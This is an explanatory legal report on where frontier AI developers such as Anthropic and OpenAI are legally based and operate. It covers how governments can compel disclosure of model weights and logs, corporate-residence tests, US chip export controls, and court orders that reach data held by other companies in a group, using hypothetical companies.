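# Where Frontier AI Developers Are Legally Based, Where They Operate, and What Governments Can Make Them Disclose

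## What a frontier developer consists of and how states reach it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Such a company has a legal home, the country whose law treats it as a domestic company, and operational locations, the places where its staff, offices and computers are. The operational locations may be in a dozen countries. Governments can use either connection to make demands on a developer, and they may want two things it holds, model weights and logs. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Logs are the stored records of what users typed, what the model answered, and when and from which account.

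Whether a developer can have its legal home in one country and its operations in another became a practical question in 2026. In a dispute over military use of Claude, the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in June it ordered the company to keep foreign nationals away from its two strongest models, but reversed the order within weeks. People abroad proposed different ways for Anthropic to leave. London's mayor offered help to "expand operations further" there, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. British officials prepared proposals for a larger London office and a second stock-market listing, as Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic pentru extinderea operațiunilor* reported from the Financial Times. A petition, *Invite Anthropic to relocate legal headquarters to Europe*, proposed moving only the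 legal headquarters. A larger office would move staff, a listing would bring in other shareholders, and moving the legal headquarters might change little beyond the paperwork. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could block a real departure and probably would.

### The parts of a developer

"Anthropic" is shorthand for a group of companies, of which Anthropic, PBC is the one that sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, meaning that its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The filing lists its principal executive offices at a San Francisco address that Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* identified as a mail drop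 popular with local start-ups, so the address is a poor guide to where anyone works.

That company has subsidiaries in the UK, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to the filing as reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and the terms expressly exclude its affiliates as parties. A French consumer on those terms therefore has a contract with the Irish company but not the Delaware one. The contract alone does not settle which company stores that user's logs, or where. Another subsidiary leases chips from the American manufacturer Broadcom, according to contracts attached to the filing and described in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest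 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The model running on those chips may belong to a different company from the subsidiary that owes the rent.

Directors matter to a state because they can give instructions to the rest of the group. At Anthropic, the power to choose them is split. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through their own company, have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders' company therefore has most of the stockholder votes but cannot choose most of the board. Which company counts as the group's ultimate parent, the one at the top that no other company controls, depends on the test of control a law uses.

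A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft kept a 27% stake in the business when the structure changed in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to Delaware News (2025). In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI also agreed that both the nonprofit and the business would have their headquarters in California. That promise is subject to the boards' legal duties and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission, which leaves some room for argument. Still, if OpenAI wanted to relocate, it would have to deal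 with at least one state's attorney general as well as the federal government.

A state can reach a developer most directly through its staff. Mediafax reported that Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain, 60 of them researchers, and that OpenAI planned to make London its largest research centre outside the United States. Anthropic also has offices in Tokyo and Bengaluru, and opened one in Singapore in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. A court can summon employees or fine them for refusing an order, and a government can act on staff without going to court. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, counted 219 people whom US authorities approved for skilled-worker (H-1B) visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The company told investors that its political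 engagement might expose employees on such visas to targeted visa actions.

Most of the computers that frontier developers use belong to other companies. Over the next seven to ten years, Anthropic is due to pay Google about $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion or more and Microsoft $44.9 billion for cloud computing, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. Some of this capacity is abroad. Anthropic serves Indian users from machines in India that it rents from Amazon, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T's *Explained* (2026). A machine can run a model only if the weights are loaded on it, so there is presumably a working copy of Claude's weights on an American company's machines in an Indian data centre. Weights and logs are files stored on these computers, wherever the developer is legally based, and each cloud provider is another company to which a state can send an order. How much a provider could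 hand over depends on whether it can read what its customers store and run.

Finally, a developer needs money and customers, and a government that cannot act against it directly may be able to forbid a bank, an investor or a large customer to deal with it. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

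### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three powers. The power to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) covers whose conduct the state's laws may govern. The power to judge (jurisdiction to adjudicate) covers who can be brought before its courts. The power to make people comply (jurisdiction to enforce) covers seizing property, freezing accounts, shutting down services and imprisoning people.

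A state's powers to make laws and decide cases can reach far beyond its borders. A parliament can pass a law that every AI company with users in the country must keep its logs for a year, and a court can rule against a company that never appears. Enforcement is much more local, because one state's officers may not search premises or make arrests in another state without its consent. A judgment against an absent company has little effect until the state can reach something or someone connected to it, such as an office, a bank balance, a rack of servers, or a director changing planes in the country. Otherwise, the state has to persuade the other state to help, which takes time and may fail.

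A state with a large enough economy can sometimes reach a target that has no presence there by acting on those the target depends on. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives the example of MBaer, a Swiss bank. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer. The next day, facing the loss of access to dollars, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure, but it would have applied to American banks, so US officials needed no one in Zurich to enforce it.

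A state also needs a ground for claiming authority, and international law recognises several. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most relevant here. Under the territorial principle, a state may govern conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may govern its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. The two often overlap, and neither alone gives a government control over a data centre. The paper points out that control depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

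Their figures give some idea of how often the two principles point to different governments. They collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and recorded the nationality of each operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, compared with 5% by value for Chinese companies. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share by value was 56%. These numbers are rough because the data stop in 2024, investment is a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could identify no operator for about half of the projects. Even so, the gap between 18% and 48% means that American operators are concentrated in the most expensive sites, the kind that a frontier developer would need.

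Several states can have claims over the same developer. For example, an Irish company might have its researchers in London, run its model in a Norwegian data centre rented from an American cloud company, and have many of its customers in Japan.

- Norway has a territorial claim to whatever happens on the machines, and its police can walk in.
- Britain has a territorial claim to what the researchers do, and its courts can summon them.
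- Ireland can give orders to the developer, and the United States to the landlord, each on the ground of nationality and each with the company's own offices and accounts to act on.
- Japan can make rules because the service has effects there. With no office or server to seize, it would probably have to block the service or stop Japanese customers from paying.

If the developer moves its incorporation from Ireland to Canada, Canada replaces Ireland as its state of incorporation, and the other four governments keep the power they had over it.

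### The kinds of order

Compelled disclosure is a legally binding demand to hand over information or give access to it. Names and details vary by country, but most demands take one of the few forms below, and the last often accompanies the others.

- Subpoena: a demand, common in the United States, to testify or hand over specified records, which the recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow.
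- Search warrant: a judge's permission for officers to search a place or an account and take what the warrant describes.
- Production order: a court's command to whoever holds certain material to hand it over or let officers see it.
- Regulator's information request: a written demand from an authority that supervises, say, data protection or competition, usually with fines for silence or false answers.
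- Intelligence order: a demand, normally secret, to help a security agency with surveillance.
- Secrecy order: a ban on telling the customer, or anyone else, that a demand exists.

When officers search a building under a warrant, they take the material themselves, so the building has to be on their own territory. Most of the other demands order the recipient to hand over the material. Their force depends on whether the state can punish the recipient for refusing, so storing files abroad does not by itself put them out of reach. The CLOUD Act, a US statute of 2018, makes this explicit for data that American providers control.

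Secrecy makes it hard to know how often any of this happens. Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish reports on the demands they receive, but these reports only count sealed orders and don't describe them. Chavez notes that US law lets the companies report national security demands only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay.

### Disclosure and cut-off

A government can also order a company to stop supplying something, a power separate from compelled disclosure and, in the United States, based on different laws. Chavez calls the power to cut off supply the "kill switch" and compelled disclosure the "long arm", and complains that European officials conflate them. The United States cuts off supply mainly through sanctions and export controls. Sanctions let the Treasury forbid companies to deal with a named person or body, and export controls let the Commerce Department bar the supply of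 technology by destination, use or type of user, including by nationality. The government compels disclosure through ordinary criminal process and intelligence law. For example, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let it compel providers to secretly help monitor foreigners abroad. That authority lapsed in June 2026, though collection under existing certifications continues into 2027.

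After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, reports said that he had lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service altogether. Nobody had to hand over any messages. Under a disclosure order, by contrast, the service carries on as usual, and the customer may never learn that anyone has read the files.

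A safeguard against one power can therefore be useless against the other, and encryption is the clearest example. If only the customer holds the key, a provider ordered to hand over files can produce only scrambled ones. However, data generally has to be readable while a model is working on it, and encryption does little to hide who contacted whom and when. Encryption can't prevent a cut-off, because a provider can switch off an encrypted service as easily as any other. Contracts can't prevent one either, because a sanctions order overrides them. According to Chavez, they can at most slow a cut-off or give a customer grounds to challenge it.

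European ownership protects against some American powers more than others. A European company would largely escape ordinary American disclosure demands if it had no American parent, subsidiary or landlord able to reach its data. US agencies could still intercept its data, because Executive Order 12333 lets them tap networks abroad without an order to any company, whatever its nationality. The US government could also still have the company cut off if it ran on American chips, software or models, because the suppliers would have to obey. Chavez concludes from this that European ownership rules have only a limited effect. That seems right for cut-offs, at least while the supply chain stays as it is, but somewhat too strong for disclosure, which depends a good deal on which company holds the data.

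Some safeguards against one government give another more power over a developer. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could use it if the US government forced the company to stop service. If a developer likewise kept a copy of its model weights abroad, a partner with its own computers could keep the model running through a cut-off. But the courts of the country where the partner held the copy could order it to hand over the weights.

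## Which country counts as a developer's legal home

In the last example, a developer changed its legal home by replacing its Irish incorporation with a Canadian one. The country of incorporation is only one meaning of "legal home". A judge, a tax inspector, a data protection authority and an export official may place the same company in different countries because they apply rules written for different purposes.

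To see how far the answers diverge, suppose a developer called Liffey AI is incorporated in Ireland and has a small sales office in Dublin. Its directors and top executives all work in San Francisco, and it trains its models in a data centre in Norway.

### Incorporation and the real seat

The simplest test is the place of incorporation, the country under whose law the founders formed the company. Anyone can check it in a public register. The law of that place usually governs the company's internal affairs, such as directors' duties and shareholders' votes, so Delaware law governs Anthropic's wherever its board meets. By this test Liffey is Irish, even if none of its directors has ever been to Dublin. Irish law requires one director who lives in the European Economic Area, unless the company buys a €25,000 bond.

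Some European countries, most famously Germany, traditionally treated a company's legal home as its real seat, the place where managers turn the company's basic decisions into day-to-day business. If managers ran a foreign company from Germany, German courts could refuse to recognise it as a company. The EU's Court of Justice has largely ended this for companies formed in the EU. In *Centros* (1999), it held that Denmark had to register the branch of an English company, even though the company did no business in England and a Danish couple had formed it to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. In *Überseering* (2002), it held that Germany had to let a Dutch company sue in German courts, even though those courts considered that the company's administration had moved to Germany.

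The real seat still matters for companies from outside the EU, unless a treaty protects them. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a German partnership. Liffey's real seat is in California, but California generally applies the law of the place of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, so a German judge who applied the real-seat rule would probably still end up applying Irish law.

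### The nerve centre

American federal courts treat a corporation as a citizen of both the place where it is incorporated and its principal place of business. The Supreme Court defined "principal place of business" in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). Employees in California had sued Hertz, the car rental company, over their pay. Hertz wanted to move the case to a federal court, which it could do only if it was not a citizen of California. The lower courts had compared how much business Hertz did in each state and found that it did the most in California, where about a fifth of its staff worked.

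The Supreme Court rejected that comparison. It held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve centre", the place where its officers "direct, control, and coordinate" its activities. This will normally be the headquarters, but not if the office is used only for board meetings or is "nothing more than a mail drop box". The San Francisco mail drop that Anthropic lists as its principal executive offices would therefore prove little, though the offices where its executives work would count.

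Liffey's nerve centre is in San Francisco. If its executives worked in Dublin and only its directors flew to California, for quarterly meetings, the nerve centre would be in Dublin. The size of the Norwegian data centre doesn't matter in either case. The nerve centre's location affects more than the choice between state and federal courts. Since *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), American courts can generally hear any kind of claim against a company, including one about events abroad, only where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business.

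### Tax residence

A country taxes its resident companies more broadly than foreign ones, often on their worldwide profits. The United States bases tax residence only on where a company is incorporated, so it treats Liffey as foreign even though everyone who runs the company lives in California. It can still tax the profits of Liffey's American business. Ireland treats a company incorporated there as resident unless a tax treaty assigns it to another country, so Liffey is an Irish tax resident.

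Britain adds a second test, which is where a company's central management and control is located. The test comes from a 1906 case in which the House of Lords held that De Beers was resident in Britain for tax. De Beers was registered in South Africa and mined diamonds there, but the directors who made its important decisions met in London. If Liffey's board met in London rather than San Francisco, Britain and Ireland could both claim the company as a tax resident, and their treaty would require the two tax authorities to agree on one country.

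### Main establishment under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a company's "main establishment" to decide which national authority leads when the company handles personal data in several countries. The main establishment is the place of the company's central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides why and how to use the data and has the power to carry out those decisions. A company with a main establishment deals mostly with one authority, while a company without one may face a separate investigation in every EU country where it has users.

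OpenAI acquired a European home of this kind while Italy's data protection authority was investigating ChatGPT. OpenAI had no office in the EU when the investigation began in 2023. In February 2024, OpenAI Ireland Limited became responsible for the personal data of European users. When the Italian authority closed its case that December, it sent the file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters in Ireland.

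Naming an Irish company in a privacy policy may not be enough, though. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said in a February 2024 opinion that a central administration in the EU is a main establishment only if it takes the decisions about the data and can have them carried out. If people outside the EU take those decisions, the company has no main establishment. Liffey is in that position if people in San Francisco decide what to do with users' conversations. The Irish, Italian and French authorities could then each investigate it, as could Norway's, because Norway also applies the GDPR.

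### The headquarters test in US chip controls

The most consequential test for a frontier developer may be the one in US export controls, because it affects who can buy or rent the chips that training requires. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, introduced the test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the export regulations, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), requires sellers to get a licence to export advanced AI chips for any entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

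The test has two parts. A company run from Beijing meets the first even if it wants the chips for a branch in Dublin. An Irish subsidiary with its own Irish management meets the second if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Beijing. The purpose was to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

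For about a year it was unclear whether the test still applied to the most powerful chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved that part of the requirement into a new worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system. According to Quartz (2026), this left it unclear whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips through overseas subsidiaries without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout and covered every destination outside the United States. A seller therefore cannot rely on a customer's address in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*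 (2026). BIS let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, until further notice.

A Chinese company could still get around the test by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, and many did. BIS responded with a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in force since 19 November 2026. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP, a measure of computing power) "to or for" companies that meet the headquarters test.

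TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to pass the 12 million limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), or 334 of the newer B200s. Frontier training uses far more chips than this. An operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting the chips between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network.

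In the same rule, BIS reinterpreted the older section 744.23. It now maintains that exporting chips "for an entity" has always included exporting them to a data centre where that entity uses more than half of the computing power. The two limits catch different arrangements:

- A data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a company headquartered in Shanghai. That is about 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but it is 60% of the centre's capacity, so the older section applies on BIS's reading.
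- A data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 800 to the same company. That is only 8% of its capacity but about 12.7 million TPP, so the new section applies.

Neither section covers chips in a data centre inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. The rule's legal basis is also open to doubt. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill.

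### What "headquartered" means

The test depends entirely on the word "headquartered", which BIS has applied for three years without publishing a definition. Lenovo, the computer maker, told BIS that more and more multinationals had headquarters in two or more countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). It proposed exempting companies whose day-to-day operations were not directed by anyone in a restricted country, even if their ultimate parent was there. The US-China Business Council asked for "metrics" and examples, and SIIA, a software trade association, asked for a clear definition.

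The guidance of May 2026 repeats the word "headquartered" without defining it. An earlier BIS document, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), includes the example of a company located in China but headquartered in the United States, so having an office or factory in a country is not enough to be headquartered there. Lawyers who reviewed the November 2026 rule noticed other undefined terms, such as "remote access" and "significant volume", but none reported a definition of "headquartered".

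The licence requirement refers only to headquarters, but paraphrases of the rule can mislead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering entities located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled from the listed countries, which would include a French company whose Chinese owner had a controlling stake. The words about ownership and control come from a note on what sellers must find out about a data centre's customers. The note still matters, because if the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt first. Holland & Knight think the note widens the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

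Without a definition, the most natural reading is close to the nerve centre, the place from which executives actually run the company. The registered office alone would be a poor reading, because a company could then avoid the test by registering elsewhere. When a customer's status is unclear, cautious sellers will probably refuse the sale or apply for a licence.

Liffey can buy chips under this test because neither Dublin nor San Francisco is in a listed country, but it still matters which city counts as its headquarters. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there (National Law Review, 2026). A supplier using this exemption has to file monthly reports instead. If Liffey opened a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier could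 use the exemption if San Francisco counted as the headquarters but would need a licence if Dublin did.

The table shows where each test places Liffey now and where it would place the company if its directors and executives moved to Dublin and made all their decisions there.

| Test | Directors and executives in San Francisco | Directors and executives in Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Ireland | Ireland |
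| Real seat | California | Ireland |
| Nerve centre | California | Ireland |
| Tax residence | Ireland | Ireland |
| Main establishment (GDPR) | None | Ireland |
| Headquarters (US chip controls) | Probably the United States | Probably Ireland |

Norway is not in the table, although the most expensive part of the work happens there and the weights are stored there. Moving all the training to another country would not change any of the six answers, but moving a few people to Dublin changes four of them.

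### Chinese developers with parents elsewhere

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their prospectuses, Zhipu is a joint stock company incorporated in mainland China and headquartered in Beijing, so it counts as Chinese under most of the tests. MiniMax's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its head office in Shanghai, a common structure for Chinese technology companies with foreign investors. Companies with this structure usually use a Cayman exempted company, which by law must do business mainly outside the islands.

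The US chip controls restrict MiniMax because they use a headquarters test, and its Cayman parent is clearly headquartered in Shanghai. A subsidiary in Singapore would also be restricted because of its parent. If the controls used the place of incorporation instead, MiniMax would not be restricted, because the Cayman Islands are not in Group D:5.

Chinese authorities can also treat a Cayman company as Chinese. Under China's tax law, a company incorporated abroad is a Chinese resident if its "de facto management body" is in China, meaning the people who have overall control of its business, staff, accounts and property. Separately, China's securities regulator treats a foreign parent's listing abroad as that of a Chinese company if Chinese companies account for at least half of the group's revenue, profit or assets, and if its main business or most of its senior managers are in China. A Cayman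 parent can therefore be useful to investors without exempting the group from either government's rules.

A parent company in Singapore is harder to classify when its managers have moved there too, as at Manus, a maker of AI agents that relocated from China. If the executives run the company from Singapore, it is difficult to call it headquartered in China, even if the founders are Chinese and the early research took place there. BIS seems to have had such moves in mind. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS said sellers must check ownership and control so that companies cannot avoid the restrictions "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review. Those checks would identify a founder who lives in Shanghai and controls a Singapore company. It is unclear whether the company would then need a licence, because that requirement still depends on where it is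 headquartered.

The US government can also restrict a company by name, without deciding which country is its legal home. In January 2025 it added Zhipu to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Moving Zhipu's headquarters would not by itself have lifted the restriction.

### Ships, flags and the genuine link

Ships have long had legal homes that exist mainly on paper. Every ship needs a nationality, which it gets by registering in a country and flying its flag. Owners often choose a country with low fees and light rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, though few of the owners live in those countries. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

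The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. The *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea arrested it in 1997 for selling fuel to fishing boats off Guinea's coast. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that Saint Vincent had no right to bring the case because it had no genuine link to the ship. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states supervise their ships properly and does not entitle other states to challenge a registration. It awarded Saint Vincent about $2.1 million.

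The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to companies in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970. The company supplied electricity in Spain, most of its shareholders were reportedly Belgian, and it was incorporated in Canada. The court held that Belgium could not sue Spain over the company's treatment, because that right belonged to Canada. In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission proposed an exception. Under its draft articles, a company has the nationality of a state other than the one where it is incorporated if foreigners control it, it has no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in that other state. Liffey has a sales office in Dublin, so a dispute about its nationality might depend on whether that office amounts to substantial business.

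A flag protects a ship from other countries' authorities more than incorporation protects a developer. On the high seas, with few exceptions, only the flag state may stop a ship, and the owner chooses that state by deciding where to register. A developer's computers are always in some country's territory, so they are more like a ship in port. Port states inspect foreign ships under any flag and can detain unsafe ones, and many inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor safety record.

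States generally accept a company's place of incorporation as its home when deciding whether it exists or who may speak for it, even if it operates elsewhere. They are much less willing to do so when that would let someone escape a tax or a prohibition. The United States, for example, normally decides tax residence by incorporation but makes an exception for American companies that move abroad on paper. If a foreign company takes over an American one and the old shareholders end up with at least 80% of the new parent, US law treats the parent as American for tax. The exception does not apply if the group has substantial business in the new country, which the Treasury defines as at least a quarter of its staff, assets and income. An American developer that moved its incorporation to Ireland in this way but left its researchers in San Francisco would be legally incorporated in Ireland but still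 owe US tax as an American company.

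## When an order to one company in a group reaches another's data

The company in a developer's group that a government can easily reach may not be the one that holds the data. American prosecutors might serve an order on a company in San Francisco for logs that an Irish company in the same group stores in Dublin. They can enforce the order only if a court has jurisdiction over the San Francisco company and that company has possession, custody or control of the logs. Otherwise, they have to serve another company or ask Ireland for mutual legal assistance, the treaty process by which one state gathers evidence for another.

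Heron is an invented group of companies. Its parent, Heron Inc., is incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco. Heron Ireland, in Dublin, has the contracts with European users and stores their logs. Heron Singapore owns a data centre in Singapore, where it stores the logs of Asian users. Heron Inc. owns all the shares in both.

### Power over the company

General jurisdiction is a court's power to hear any kind of claim against a company. *Daimler*, the 2014 case that normally limits this power to the company's place of incorporation and principal place of business, also dealt with corporate groups. Argentine residents had sued Daimler, the German carmaker, in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary helped the military dictatorship kidnap and kill workers. To establish jurisdiction, they relied on another subsidiary, which sold Daimler's cars in California. The court held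 that those sales, 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide total, would not make Daimler "at home" in California even if they counted as its own. Having an American subsidiary therefore does not by itself bring a foreign parent under general jurisdiction.

Specific jurisdiction covers companies with weaker ties to a place, but only for claims connected with those ties. The company must have "minimum contacts" with the place, meaning that it deliberately did business there, even if only a little. In *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, an appeals court held that a German cloud provider could be sued in the United States because it regularly sold to American customers through its website (Inside Privacy, 2019).

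The same limits apply when someone wants records from a company they are not suing. Gucci demanded Bank of China's records on people who sold counterfeit handbags. An appeals court held in 2014 that the bank's New York branches did not create general jurisdiction. The trial judge then found specific jurisdiction because the sellers had moved money through an account that the bank used in New York. When the bank still refused to hand over the records, the judge fined it $50,000 a day.

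An American court therefore has general jurisdiction over Heron Inc. but not over Heron Ireland. It could have specific jurisdiction over Heron Ireland if that company sold to Americans, but a French user's logs would have little to do with those sales.

These limits come from the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which binds the states. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, does not impose the same limits on federal courts. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. One group won $655.5 million, then lost it on appeal because the attacks had too little connection with the United States. Congress responded with a 2019 statute that treated the two bodies as consenting to such suits if they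 made certain payments to attackers or their families, or carried out certain activities in the United States. The Court upheld the statute because it was narrow and concerned conduct closely related to the United States, but did not decide how much further Congress could go.

*Fuld* leaves *Daimler*'s limits in place for most lawsuits, because federal courts ordinarily follow the jurisdictional rules of the state where they sit. The exceptions include cases in which a federal statute authorises jurisdiction, and claims under federal law against a defendant that no state's courts could reach. The latter exception matters for a foreign developer, and judges have handled it in different ways:

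- In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Rodriguez v. Imperial Brands* that minimum contacts were no longer necessary as long as jurisdiction was reasonable. It still dismissed the claims against two British companies, finding that the burden on them would be "severe". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Eleventh Circuit Applies Fuld in Helms-Burton Case* (2026) objects that this approach could expose foreign companies to American antitrust claims without any American contacts.
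- In *Gligorov v. Brunei*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., avoided the question because the plaintiff had conceded that jurisdiction must be reasonable, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit on Personal Jurisdiction in Foreign-Cubed Cases*.
- A trial court in Pennsylvania went on using minimum contacts in an antitrust case, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Personal Jurisdiction in Federal Antitrust Litigation Post-Fuld* (2026) reported.

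All of these were civil lawsuits, but federal warrants and grand jury subpoenas also rest on federal power, so prosecutors could argue that *Fuld* helps them too. They would need this argument most when seeking a foreign company's records on foreign users, because the company's American sales would be a weak basis for specific jurisdiction.

### What a company controls

A court with power over a company can order it to produce data it holds and data it controls but someone else holds. American courts define control in two ways. Under the "legal right" definition, a company controls data only if it is entitled to get it, for instance under a contract or because it can give orders to the holder. Under the "practical ability" definition, it is enough that the company could get the data, perhaps by logging in or asking a colleague abroad.

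The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, used the legal-right version in a price-fixing case, *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). One of the buyers wanted documents from the Swiss member of Coopers & Lybrand, an international accounting network, and served its demand on the American member. The two firms shared a name and worked together, but neither owned the other. The court held that the American firm did not control the documents because it had no legal way to make the Swiss firm hand them over.

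A New York judge took a more practical view in *Cooper Industries v. British Aerospace* (1984). The defendant sold and serviced aircraft in the United States for its British parent, and said the requested documents were in Britain. The judge ordered it to produce them, finding it inconceivable that a company servicing the planes could not get documents about them in the ordinary course of its work.

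Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, suggest placing each case on a graph, with the company's legal control over the data on one axis and its day-to-day control on the other. They infer from the cases that a company with complete control of either kind would most likely have to produce the data, while a company with neither kind would not. This fairly describes the courts that apply the practical-ability test, but the Ninth Circuit would require some legal right to the data, however easily the company's staff could open the files.

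They also find that judges expect more of a party to the case than of an outsider, because a party has a reason to hide evidence that might make it lose. A developer that only holds a suspect's logs is an outsider. If the developer itself is under investigation, a judge is likely to take a broader view of what it controls.

A branch, unlike a subsidiary, is part of the same company, so if the group keeps the data in a branch, there is no need to ask whether one company controls another's data. If Heron Inc. ran the Singapore data centre as a branch, it would already possess the logs there.

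### Parents, subsidiaries and sisters

In the original group, prosecutors can serve Heron Inc. with an order for the logs in Dublin. The American court has general jurisdiction over Heron Inc., which owns all of Heron Ireland's shares and can therefore replace any directors who refuse to cooperate. That power normally amounts to control under both versions. Inside Privacy notes that courts have often found that parents can compel their subsidiaries to provide information. The same reasoning applies to the logs in Singapore.

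The question is easy when Heron Inc. owns all of the Singapore company. Suppose instead that it owned 40%, a local telecoms firm owned the rest, and engineers in San Francisco ran the servers remotely. Heron Inc. could not replace the board on its own, so under the legal-right version, whether an order reached the data would depend on Heron's contracts. Under the practical-ability version, the engineers' access would probably be enough.

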